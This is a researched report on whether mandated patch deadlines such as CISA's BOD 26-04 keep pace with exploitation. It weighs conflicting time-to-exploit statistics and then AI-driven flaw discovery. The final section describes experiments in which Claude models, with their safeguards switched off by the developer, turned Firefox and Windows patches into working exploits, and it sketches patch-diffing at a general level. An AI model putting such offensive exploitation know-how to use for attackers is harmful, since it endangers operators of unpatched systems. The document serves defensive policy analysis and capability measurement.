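# Can mandated patch deadlines keep pace with AI-accelerated exploitation of software flaws?

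## What is a patch deadline, and when does its clock start?

A patch deadline is a rule that gives an organisation a fixed number of days to repair a known flaw in the software or hardware it runs. Such a flaw, called a vulnerability, lets an attacker do something the system's owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a change the maker makes to the software to remove the flaw. The deadlines usually bind the operator, which is the organisation that runs the affected system, and not the company that wrote the software.

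The best-known deadlines come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US cyber defence agency. Federal civilian agencies must by law obey its Binding Operational Directives (BODs). *BOD 22-01*, issued in 2021, gave agencies two weeks to fix most flaws that attackers were known to be using, and six months for flaws with identifiers from before 2021. Its successor, BOD 26-04 of 10 June 2026, cuts the time to three days for the most dangerous cases. Agencies must start working to the new timelines by 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use.

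Three days sounds fast, but how fast it is depends on the day from which one counts.

### The life of one flaw

Suppose companies use a server program to exchange files with their customers. Five years ago, a programmer wrote a routine in it that accepts a file name without checking it, so a stranger can run commands on the server by sending a specially crafted name. The table follows this hypothetical flaw from then on, counting days from the release of the patch.

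| Day | Event |
| --- | --- |
| about −1,800 | A programmer introduces the flaw |
| −49 | A researcher discovers it |
| −47 | The researcher reports it to the maker |
| −17 | The maker's engineers put the repair into the public source code |
| 0 | The maker releases the patch |
| 1 | The maker publishes the flaw's CVE record, its public identifier and description |
| 5 | An attacker breaks into a server through the flaw for the first time |
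| 10 | CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities |
| 22 | One operator installs the patch |

A clock can run between any two of these events. The 47 days from report to patch measure the maker's speed. The five days from patch to first attack are the time-to-exploit, though an analyst who starts from the CVE record will get four. For the 17 days from the first attack to the installation, the operator ran a server that attackers knew how to enter. A two-week deadline of the 2021 kind covers only the 12 days from CISA's listing to the installation, so this operator complied with two days to spare. A three-day deadline would have required installation by day 13, still eight days after the first attack.

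Researchers have worked with such life cycles for a quarter of a century. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, build on a 2015 framework that names nine dates, from the flaw's introduction to the day a user installs the solution. They added a date for an exploit's use against a victim, because the framework only had one for its publication. They also fix the start and end of every interval, because intervals measured from different starting points can't be compared.

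Much of a vulnerability's life cycle is not publicly recorded. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a disclosure date for 98% of them. They could not find when the maker received or acknowledged a report for any of them. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell how much of the total delay came from the maker.

The order of events varies too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, notes that makers usually release the patch before the CVE record appears, but details sometimes come out first, in urgent cases or when a maker does not cooperate. A CVE number can also exist for months before its entry is filled in. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traces a flaw in the mail server Apache James whose CVE number dates from early August 2017. The entry stayed empty until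 the developers released a fix and an announcement on 19 October.

### When the official clock starts

CISA's list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which held 1,766 entries in early November 2026. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that someone has attacked systems through it, and the operator has a clear action to take, such as installing the maker's update. A failed attack on a decoy machine counts as exploitation, but scanning for vulnerable systems and researchers' demonstrations do not.

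Under BOD 26-04, the clock counts calendar days and starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on one of its own systems, whichever comes first. This interpretation comes from ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), a newsletter for companies that manage other firms' computers.

Neither starting point marks when attacks began. CISA commits to updating the catalog within 24 hours of learning that a flaw is being exploited, but it may learn late. It listed 287 vulnerabilities on the catalog's first day, 3 November 2021, and that date does not show when attackers began exploiting any of them. Two listings from June 2026, both in ENKVA's account, show the lag more clearly. Attackers were already using a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft business software when Oracle released the patch on 10 June. CISA listed it on 12 June and set a due date of 15 June. In the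 other case, attacks on a flaw in a LiteSpeed plugin for web-hosting servers began in May, but CISA listed the flaw on 15 June, with a due date of 18 June. An operator who patched on the due date had been open to attack for at least two and a half weeks.

The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) also observes, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before the listing or flaws that have no patch.

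### What a patch gives away

Security specialists call attacks on a vulnerability zero-day exploitation if they happen before a patch is available, and N-day exploitation if they happen after the patch or the details are public. A deadline for installing patches can only shorten N-day exploitation, because during zero-day exploitation there is no patch to install.

It therefore matters how much of the harm comes before disclosure and how much comes after. Bilge and Dumitraş, whose 2012 work Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as a factor of 100,000. The longest part of the exposure therefore came before any deadline could have applied, but most of the attacks may have come after. Eighteen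 cases from more than a decade ago cannot establish the proportions for 2026, but they show that a long zero-day period does not by itself make a later deadline useless.

One reason for the surge is that a patch shows where the flaw was. An attacker compares the old and new versions of the program to find what changed. In the invented file server, the attacker finds a new check on file names, works out which names it rejects, and sends one of them to a server that does not have the check yet. The attacker can read the altered lines directly when the source code is public, and otherwise uses tools that turn the compiled machine code back into something readable. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) describes the job for Linux packages as finding the change that matters for security, inferring what unsafe behaviour it removed, and identifying which inputs reach that code.

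With open-source software, attackers may get a head start. *PoCEvolve* (2026) covers 26,803 CVEs whose fixes are on the code-sharing site GitHub. For 97.1% of them, developers added the fix to the public code before the CVE record appeared, with a median gap of 18 days and a mean of 147. For part of that time there may be no release containing the fix, so attackers can read it before operators can install it. A security fix is not always recognizable among hundreds of other changes, and the count excludes software whose code is not public. But any software maker has to send customers the fix to protect them, and anyone who receives it can study it.

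### Remediation and mitigation

An operator who has no patch, or cannot install it yet, can still remove the affected system or mitigate the flaw. Removing the system counts as remediation, as does removing the vulnerability from it. Mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit. For instance, the company in the hypothetical file server example could block all connections except those from known customers. The flaw would still be there on day 22, but strangers could no longer reach it.

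Regulators distinguish fixing a flaw from mitigating it slightly differently than engineers do, and a well-chosen mitigation can lawfully give an organization more time. The 2021 directive required agencies to take systems they could not update off the network, and CISA accepted isolation as a form of removal. BOD 26-04 ties the deadline partly to the system's exposure, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a system off the internet can change the required timeline. FedRAMP similarly lets cloud providers mitigate a flaw until attackers can no longer reach it over the internet or automate the attack, after which it no longer needs full remediation.

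Neither remedy removes an intruder who is already inside. If someone broke into the file server on day 5 and created an administrator account, the patch on day 22 closes the original hole but leaves the account in place. This is why, in some cases, BOD 26-04 also orders forensic triage, a quick examination of the system for signs of an earlier break-in.

### Which flaws come first

Empirical Security, a firm that forecasts exploitation, counts more than 318,000 published CVEs, and no operator treats them all as urgent. Two scores help operators decide which ones are.

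The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on properties of the flaw. The NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and those of 9.0 or higher "critical". The base score does not reflect whether attackers are using the flaw. One of the flaws CISA listed in June 2026, in Cisco network software, scored only 6.5.

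The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, and *Ties at the Top* (2026) explains that its operators publish new values daily. The argument for using it is that it saves effort. Empirical Security says in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that a policy of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher can require an organisation to act on more than half of all published vulnerabilities. The firm sells services around EPSS and has an interest in the comparison, but CISA reasoned similarly in its 2021 directive, which put the share of known vulnerabilities that attackers had ever used at under 4%.

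Unlike EPSS, which estimates the likelihood of future exploitation, the KEV catalog records exploitation that has already happened. A deadline that starts with a KEV listing therefore spares operators much needless work, but the clock usually starts only after somebody has suffered an attack, or at least an attempted one.

### Why anyone mandates a deadline

Operators have a reason to patch promptly without an order, since the server at risk is their own, but the burden of patching is immediate and obvious. Staff have to test the patch and take the system out of service, and sometimes the patch breaks something. CISA allows for this by withdrawing a flaw from the catalog if the maker's update causes a problem worse than the flaw. The benefit of patching is an attack that does not happen, perhaps months later, and nobody sees it. *COMMAND* (2022), a proposal for security mandates that come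 with compensation, argues similarly that computer users have little reason to accept a slower machine when they cannot tell how much safer it has become. It proposes paying them, for example through tax credits. A deadline costs the government less than compensation would, because the operator bears the expense.

Much of the harm also falls on people other than the operator. The LiteSpeed flaw let an attacker with one customer's account take control of a shared server and every website on it. The hosting company had to patch the server, but its customers stood to lose their sites. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality. It is a standard argument for regulation, because an operator that considers only its own losses will patch more slowly than its customers want. The same is true of a government agency that keeps citizens' records.

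*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) offers another reason to aim the rule at operators. In its mathematical model, installing patches takes far longer than writing them. Writing patches faster hardly changes the share of systems open to attack, but installing them faster lowers it a good deal, even if attackers produce exploits instantly. The model predates the recent advances in AI, but it supports shortening installation time, which is what a deadline tries to do.

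All this supports having a deadline but gives little guidance on how long it should be. For the invented file server, suppose attackers reach nearly every exposed machine between day 5 and day 8. A three-day rule that expires on day 13 and a two-week rule that expires on day 24 are then both too late to prevent the break-ins, though either may still limit what the intruders do next. If attackers instead work through their targets over several months, day 13 is early enough for the three-day rule to prevent many break-ins. A copy of the same program on a closed internal network may face no attack until much later, if ever. The length of a deadline therefore has to be judged for each kind of flaw and system, by whether it expires before attackers have done most of the harm they would otherwise do.

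## How quickly are flaws exploited, and what do the figures measure?

Whether a patch deadline is short enough depends on how soon attackers exploit the flaw. Several organisations publish figures on this, and those for 2025 range from minus 7 days to plus 120, mostly because the organisations count different things.

The best-known series comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time-to-exploit, counted from the release of the patch, at 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers exploited flaws before the patch came out.

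VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on vulnerabilities, measures time to exploitation from the publication of a flaw's CVE record. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examines the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its own catalog of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. For 23.43% of them, the evidence of exploitation dated from publication day or earlier, compared with 28.93% in 2025. The median gap between publication and evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

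The security company Rapid7 measures how long a flaw takes to reach CISA's catalog. In its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), the median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. The fourth series is the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard whose steep curve has circulated widely. Its *Methodology* gives a median of 771 days for flaws with 2018 identifiers and zero for those with 2025 identifiers.

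| Series | Interval | Flaws included for 2025 | Result for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandiant | Patch to first known attack | Those Mandiant and Google track as exploited | Mean −7 days (estimate) |
| Garrity | CVE publication to first evidence of attack | Those with first evidence of attack in 2025, whatever their age | Median 120 days |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication to CISA listing | Those CISA lists | Median 5.0 days |
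| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication to first evidence of attack | Exploited flaws with a 2025 identifier | Median 0 days |

The medians of 120 days and zero rest largely on the same records. VulnCheck's catalog supplies 74% of the dashboard's exploitation dates, according to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*. The two series sort flaws into years differently. If attackers first used a flaw from 2019 in 2025, Garrity counts it in 2025 with a gap of about six years, while the Clock assigns it to 2019. Older flaws make up much of Garrity's group. VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* (2026) found that only 47.7% of the 884 flaws added in 2025 had identifiers from that year.

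The two sources report different percentages but nearly the same number of quickly exploited flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, found evidence of exploitation by publication day for 28.96% of the 884 flaws, or 256. The Clock's share for 2025 is 54% of 483 flaws, or 261. The percentages differ mainly because Garrity's total includes more slowly exploited flaws.

### Why a negative mean can mislead

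The mean time from patch to first exploitation can be negative even when attackers first exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, eight of them for the first time 5 days after the patch and the other two 55 days before it. The mean is minus 7 days, the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025, but the median is plus 5. An operator who installed every patch within four days would have patched eight of the ten flaws before the first attack.

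In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, takes the mean of minus 7 as evidence that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may be true, but it does not follow from the mean.

Mandiant's sample for 2023 shows the opposite mismatch from the invented example, where the mean is negative although most of the flaws are not zero-days. The mean in 2023 was plus 5 days, down from 32 in 2021–22, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Yet attackers had used 97 of the 138 flaws, or 70%, before a patch existed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoid such averages and report zero-days and N-days separately, because the two groups produce intervals of opposite sign.

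For a patching rule, the 41 N-days in the 2023 sample matter most. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of them (about 5) within a day, 29% (about 12) within a week and 56% (about 23) within a month. An operator who patched within seven days would have beaten the first known attack on the 29 or so not exploited in the first week. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* notes that nearly all 41 were exploited within six months. The sample is small and three years old, but it is a better guide to the time available for patching than the overall mean.

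It is also unclear why the mean fell by 12 days between 2023 and 2025. The number of zero-days did not rise over that period. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat-intelligence group, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Attackers may have reached N-days faster, or started using zero-days longer before the patch. Investigators may also have become better at tracing break-ins back to their start. In the example of ten flaws, if they discovered that one of the two early attacks began 155 days before the patch, not 55, the mean would drop from minus 7 to minus 17, although nothing would have changed for anyone who installs patches.

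Mandiant's analysts called their 2023 figures conservative because victims and investigators seldom publish the exact date of first exploitation, and some give only a month or quarter.

### Where "28.3% within 24 hours" comes from

Many blogs say that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure, and credit Mandiant. Claw Times, for instance, attributes the figure to M-Trends 2026. The figure matches one that VulnCheck published a year earlier. In *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation*, Garrity (2025) counted 159 flaws for which public evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first quarter of 2025. For 28.3% of those flaws, the evidence appeared within a day of the CVE's publication.

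That comes to 45 flaws. The Hacker News (2025) reports that attackers used another 14 within a month and another 45 within a year, which leaves about 50 that had been public for more than a year before anyone reported an attack.

The blogs therefore have both the source and the denominator wrong. VulnCheck contributed to the second error by writing "28% of CVEs" in a press release without limiting the figure to exploited CVEs. By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited only about 1% of 2025 CVEs by the end of that year, so the share exploited within a day must be smaller still.

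All four series leave out flaws with no known attack, so an operator cannot use them to judge whether attackers will exploit a newly published flaw at all. For roughly 99 in 100 published flaws, nobody reports an attack in the same calendar year. Some attacks surely go unnoticed, but the gap between published and exploited flaws is large and growing. Garrity's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, because publications rose much faster than exploitation. In the latest half-year, newly published CVEs rose by 45% and newly exploited flaws by 10%.

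The number of flaws exploited early has also barely changed. About 200 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 196 and 194 in Garrity's comparison groups from 2024 and 2025. He cautions that it is too soon to know whether exploitation will catch up with the surge in published CVEs.

### The dispute over the Zero Day Clock

The Clock's figures are the most dramatic of the four and have drawn the most detailed criticism. The last column of this table shows the number of flaws multiplied by the published share.

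| Year in CVE identifier | Exploited flaws | Median (days) | Share exploited by publication day | Number exploited by publication day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% | about 52 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% | about 151 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% | about 212 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% | about 298 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 54% | about 261 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 68% | about 30 |

The data for recent years lack exploits that have yet to happen, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. When the Clock's last audit ran on 11 May 2026, a flaw published on 1 January 2025 was 495 days old. No flaw from 2025 could yet have shown a gap of 771 days, the median for 2018, so the recent medians would be lower even if attackers had not changed their behaviour. The site lists this among its limitations, but readers easily miss it. Tom's Hardware, for example, read one of its graphs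 as showing that no flaw from 2026 stays unused for more than six weeks. The data cannot yet include a 2026 flaw that attackers will first use in 2027, and the Clock excludes flaws that nobody ever exploits.

From 2024 to 2025, the share of exploited flaws that were exploited by publication day rose from 48% to 54%, but their number fell from about 298 to 261. The share rose only because the total number of exploited flaws was smaller for 2025, and that total will grow as attackers exploit more flaws from that year.

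Right-censoring cannot explain why the number of fast cases grew fivefold between 2018 and 2025. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points instead to how the data were collected and counted. He has an interest because he works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database that competes with VulnCheck's, but his objections are specific. Almost nobody kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018, so the early years are a poor baseline. The Clock also starts counting when the NVD publishes the CVE, and the flaw may have been public for weeks by then. The Clock counts exploitation during those weeks as a zero-day, even though defenders already knew about the flaw and may have had a patch.

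The resulting counts for 2024 differ widely. Jericho found 320 zero-days on the Clock and 89 in VulnDB, while Google counted 78. He suspects that the Clock's curve reflects skewed data more than anything else, though he says this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data. He also found that the site used two definitions of the time to exploitation at once, one ending when exploitation is confirmed and the other when an exploit becomes available.

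Zero Day Clock has since settled on confirmed exploitation and published instructions for reproducing its numbers. This improves on its original method, which treated demonstration code on GitHub as an exploit and set all negative intervals to zero. But the interval still starts with the NVD's date, and for some flaws from before 2022 the site still uses the date exploit code was published in place of a missing attack date. These substitutes make up 19% of all the dates, so the method does not treat early and late years alike. The site also discards any flaw first attacked more than 180 days before publication, reasoning that such values usually result from a late CVE number. That rule excludes zero-day attacks as long as the average one that Bilge and Dumitraş found, which most readers would presumably want to know about.

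A minority of flaws can turn the Clock's mean negative, even though the calculation drops the lowest and highest 5% of values. If 100 flaws are split in the same proportions as before, with 80 at plus 5 days and 20 at minus 55, removing five from each end leaves 90 with a mean of minus 5, although attackers first used five-sixths of them after disclosure. StackHawk (2026), a company that sells security testing, is therefore wrong to defend the Clock by arguing that a trimmed mean can turn negative only if most flaws were exploited before disclosure. Its better argument is that Google's series shows the same trend with a different starting date and sample. Improved record-keeping may still explain some of the trend in both series.

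*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites the Clock's curve as evidence that manufacturers cannot fix flaws before attackers exploit them, even though EU law requires repair "without delay". The paper notes that an exponential curve fits the medians with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. But a close fit is weak support for a forecast when the absence of late exploits from the data lowers the most recent medians.

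### How bookkeeping moves the dates

Because Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could trace every date in their dataset to its source, they could show how much the figures depend on the quality of the records. In their first run, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates on which someone had published exploit code. After they corrected this, the number of flaws that attackers seemed to have used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. In a later check, they found a catalog that filled in missing listing dates with the time the CVE was published. Accepting those dates would have raised the number from 69 to 157.

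After all corrections, the median time from disclosure to evidence of exploitation was 298 days. That figure probably overstates the delay, because nearly two-thirds of the exploitation dates are when a catalog listed the flaw, which happens after the attack. Only 875 of the 3,756 dates come from first-hand observation, mostly by decoy machines. The median covers flaws of all ages, as Garrity's does, so it should be compared with his 120 days and not with the Clock's zero.

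Some flaws receive a CVE identifier only after attackers have started using them. Such a flaw always counts as exploited before publication, however slow the attacker was. In June 2025, VulnCheck reviewed the records of Shadowserver, a group that runs decoy machines, and issued more than 32 CVEs for flaws that attackers were already using. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* (2025) gives this as one reason the share exploited by publication day rose to 32.1% in the first half of 2025.

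According to the same report, new evidence kept raising the 2024 share above the 23.6% first announced, bringing it closer to the 2025 level. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) compares 28.96% with the original 23.6%, so part of its "surge" comes from using an outdated figure for 2024. Garrity concluded that exploitation timing in 2025 was highly consistent with 2024. He also warned that exploitation on the day of publication is not always zero-day exploitation, since the patch may have come out first.

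Rapid7's series has a different weakness, because its shorter median could mean that attackers have become faster, that CISA has become faster at listing flaws, or both. The interval still matters to a US federal agency because the listing can start the countdown to its patch deadline. Rapid7 also reports that the number of severe new flaws with confirmed exploitation roughly doubled from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, after only 7 in 2022. The Clock has 450 exploited flaws with 2022 identifiers, though it covers all levels of severity. The figure of 7 is very unlikely to reflect actual exploitation in 2022, so it is a poor starting point for a trend.

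Judging by these series, attackers now exploit a few hundred flaws a year on or before the day the CVE appears. That is far more than the records show for 2018, though the number has been roughly stable since 2024. It is harder to establish whether the typical exploited flaw now comes under attack much sooner than it did eight years ago, because the early records are thin and the recent ones are incomplete.

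### After the first attack

Time-to-exploit covers only the period up to the first known victim, and most victims come later. A flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software was among the three that Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations. At least four groups of attackers probably used it before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and six more used it after. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports the same pattern for a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which at least two groups used before the late July patch and three more used after. Each flaw counts in the average as a single negative number, although more than half of the known groups began using it after a patch was available.

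A count of groups does not measure how many organisations each group broke into. Bilge and Dumitraş measured a surge in attacks after disclosure, so the later groups may do most of the damage, but a skilled group that gets in first may choose the most valuable targets.

Flaws stay useful to attackers for years after they are disclosed. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes two findings from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The agencies found that attackers have the most success with a flaw within two years of its disclosure. They also found that attackers first used most of 2023's top exploited flaws as zero-days and kept using them widely after the patches came out.

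Some flaws last much longer than two years. Cisco Talos' *The Q1 vulnerability pulse* describes CVEs going back to 2009, and about a quarter of those its analysts were tracking dated from 2024 or earlier. Empirical Security found that once someone has exploited a flaw, attackers usually return to it in bursts with quiet periods between them, so a quiet week is poor evidence that the danger has passed.

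Network equipment such as firewalls and routers is especially exposed to attackers who keep using known flaws without needing to find new ones. According to Mandiant, these devices often run for long periods without a restart, their owners patch them late, and some organisations leave them out of vulnerability management.

### How many breaches begin with a flaw

Exploiting software flaws is the most common way attackers break in, but it accounts for only about a third of breaches. In 2025 it was the starting point in 32% of the Mandiant investigations that identified one, and it ranked first for the sixth year in a row. Verizon's 2026 report, another large annual survey of breaches, puts the share at about 31%. The close agreement is reassuring, but Mandiant's sample consists of organisations that called in outside investigators, and Mandiant counts only flaws with a CVE identifier.

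The other two-thirds of Mandiant's cases started in various ways. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, accounted for 11%. Another 10% began with access that a different group had already gained, and 9% with stolen passwords. Patching doesn't prevent voice phishing or the use of stolen passwords. It might have prevented some of the 10%, if the earlier group got in through a flaw.

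Even the 32% includes break-ins that no patch could have stopped, because the three flaws Mandiant saw most often were all first exploited as zero-days, before a patch existed. Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and blames most successful intrusions on human and systemic failures.

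## How much has AI sped up the finding and exploiting of flaws?

Mandiant judged that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025, but attackers may still have used it a good deal. People who say that AI has sped up exploitation may mean that it finds more flaws, that it turns a known flaw into an exploit faster and more cheaply, that attackers rely on it in real attacks, or that this use explains the fall in time-to-exploit. Experiments from 2026 leave little doubt about the first two claims. The evidence from real attacks is newer and patchier, and AI probably explains little of the fall in time-to-exploit up to 2025.

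### Finding flaws

The best-documented search for flaws comes from the AI company Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it gave only to selected partners at first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They pointed each run at a different file so that the runs would not keep finding the same vulnerability. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and worth attention.

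A thousand AI runs searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets a stranger crash the machine over the network, along with several dozen others. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total is a fairer measure of what the discovery cost.

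Anthropic then scaled up the search in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026 about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The newer model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

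Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared these claims with Anthropic's public ledger almost five months into the project. By then, Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate, and Garrity therefore doubted that nine in ten findings are real. That doubt is fair, but most of the ledger's entries were still open, so the settled ones may not be typical.

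His evidence on severity is more damaging. Among findings that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic had given exactly the same severity rating as the model on 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers usually know better than contractors whether anyone can reach the faulty code in practice, though they may also play down flaws in their own work. Halving Anthropic's count of severe flaws in open-source software would still leave about 3,000.

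Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and he denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, the ability is already more widespread than Anthropic suggests, and the pressure to patch quickly is no lower. Some evidence supports him. Two teams independently found the PHP flaws of October 2026 with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*. One of them, the security firm Calif, used only generally available models in an audit that OpenAI funded, and said its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model.

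### More flaws, more patches

The number of published flaws has risen sharply. Garrity's figures imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, up from about 24,000 in the half-year he compares it with. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's monthly count rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Some of the additional CVEs have other causes, however, and the monthly totals also depend on how quickly the organisations that assign identifiers work through their queues.

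Half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's study let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) bases its headline on that result, but attackers do not yet appear to favour these flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's July finding that 1% of AI-discovered flaws had been exploited, about the same share as for CVEs in general. Many of these flaws had been public for only a few weeks or months, so the share may still grow.

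Operators notice the increase on patch days. SANS (2026), a security-training institute, titled its diary entry on Microsoft's July 2026 release "The AI Apocalypse is Here". Its newsletter later that month listed at least 18 Microsoft flaws with CVSS severity scores of 9.0 or higher, in products including SharePoint and the Exchange mail server. In May, Anthropic noted that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a firewall maker, had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing for some time.

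Defenders do most of this discovery, but each flaw they find leads to another patch that operators have to install. Attackers can study the patch to locate the flaw in systems that haven't installed it yet. An operator who patches slowly can therefore be temporarily worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

The amount of work this creates depends on how the fixes arrive. Mozilla's 271 fixes reached users in one automatic update, so most people only had to restart the browser. The 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's ledger were spread over 113 projects, so an operator who uses many of them has many separate updates to follow. Faster releases also add work. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox releases from monthly to roughly weekly, so a company that tests every release before installing it now has about four times as many to test, although each contains less.

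Software makers' backlogs have delayed some of the patches that operators must install. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Patching one of these flaws took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. As maintainers catch up, operators will have more patches to install.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) agrees that code will become harder to exploit but warns of a critical window of risk before then. He runs Google Cloud's security business, which sells protection for that period, but his warning also follows from the arithmetic above.

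### From patch to exploit

The most detailed test of how fast AI can exploit a patched flaw is *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers gave six Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each patch, the models received the changed code, the severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the patch, but no description of the flaw and no internet access.

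The models first had to crash the old version with an input that did not crash the new one, which proves they had found the right flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches, 13 of them within 40 minutes. The models then had to take control of the engine and read a secret from a file that should have been inaccessible. Mythos Preview did this for eight flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight within roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, the best publicly available model in the test, produced 11 crashes and two exploits.

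The patches took far longer than an hour to reach users. Mozilla had added them to its public source code a median of 19 days before releasing them, so an attacker with such a model could have had exploits ready before any user could install the fixes.

Windows was a harder test because its source code is secret. The same team used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and the models had to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It gained full control with eight, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 caused crashes with 15 flaws but never gained full control. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 N-days had taken a month or more to exploit.

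These results don't quite support the team's claim that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. The model failed on 10 of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows ones, and the published times are the fastest of three attempts. The Firefox test left out the browser's other layers of protection, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Anthropic also switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests. An attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

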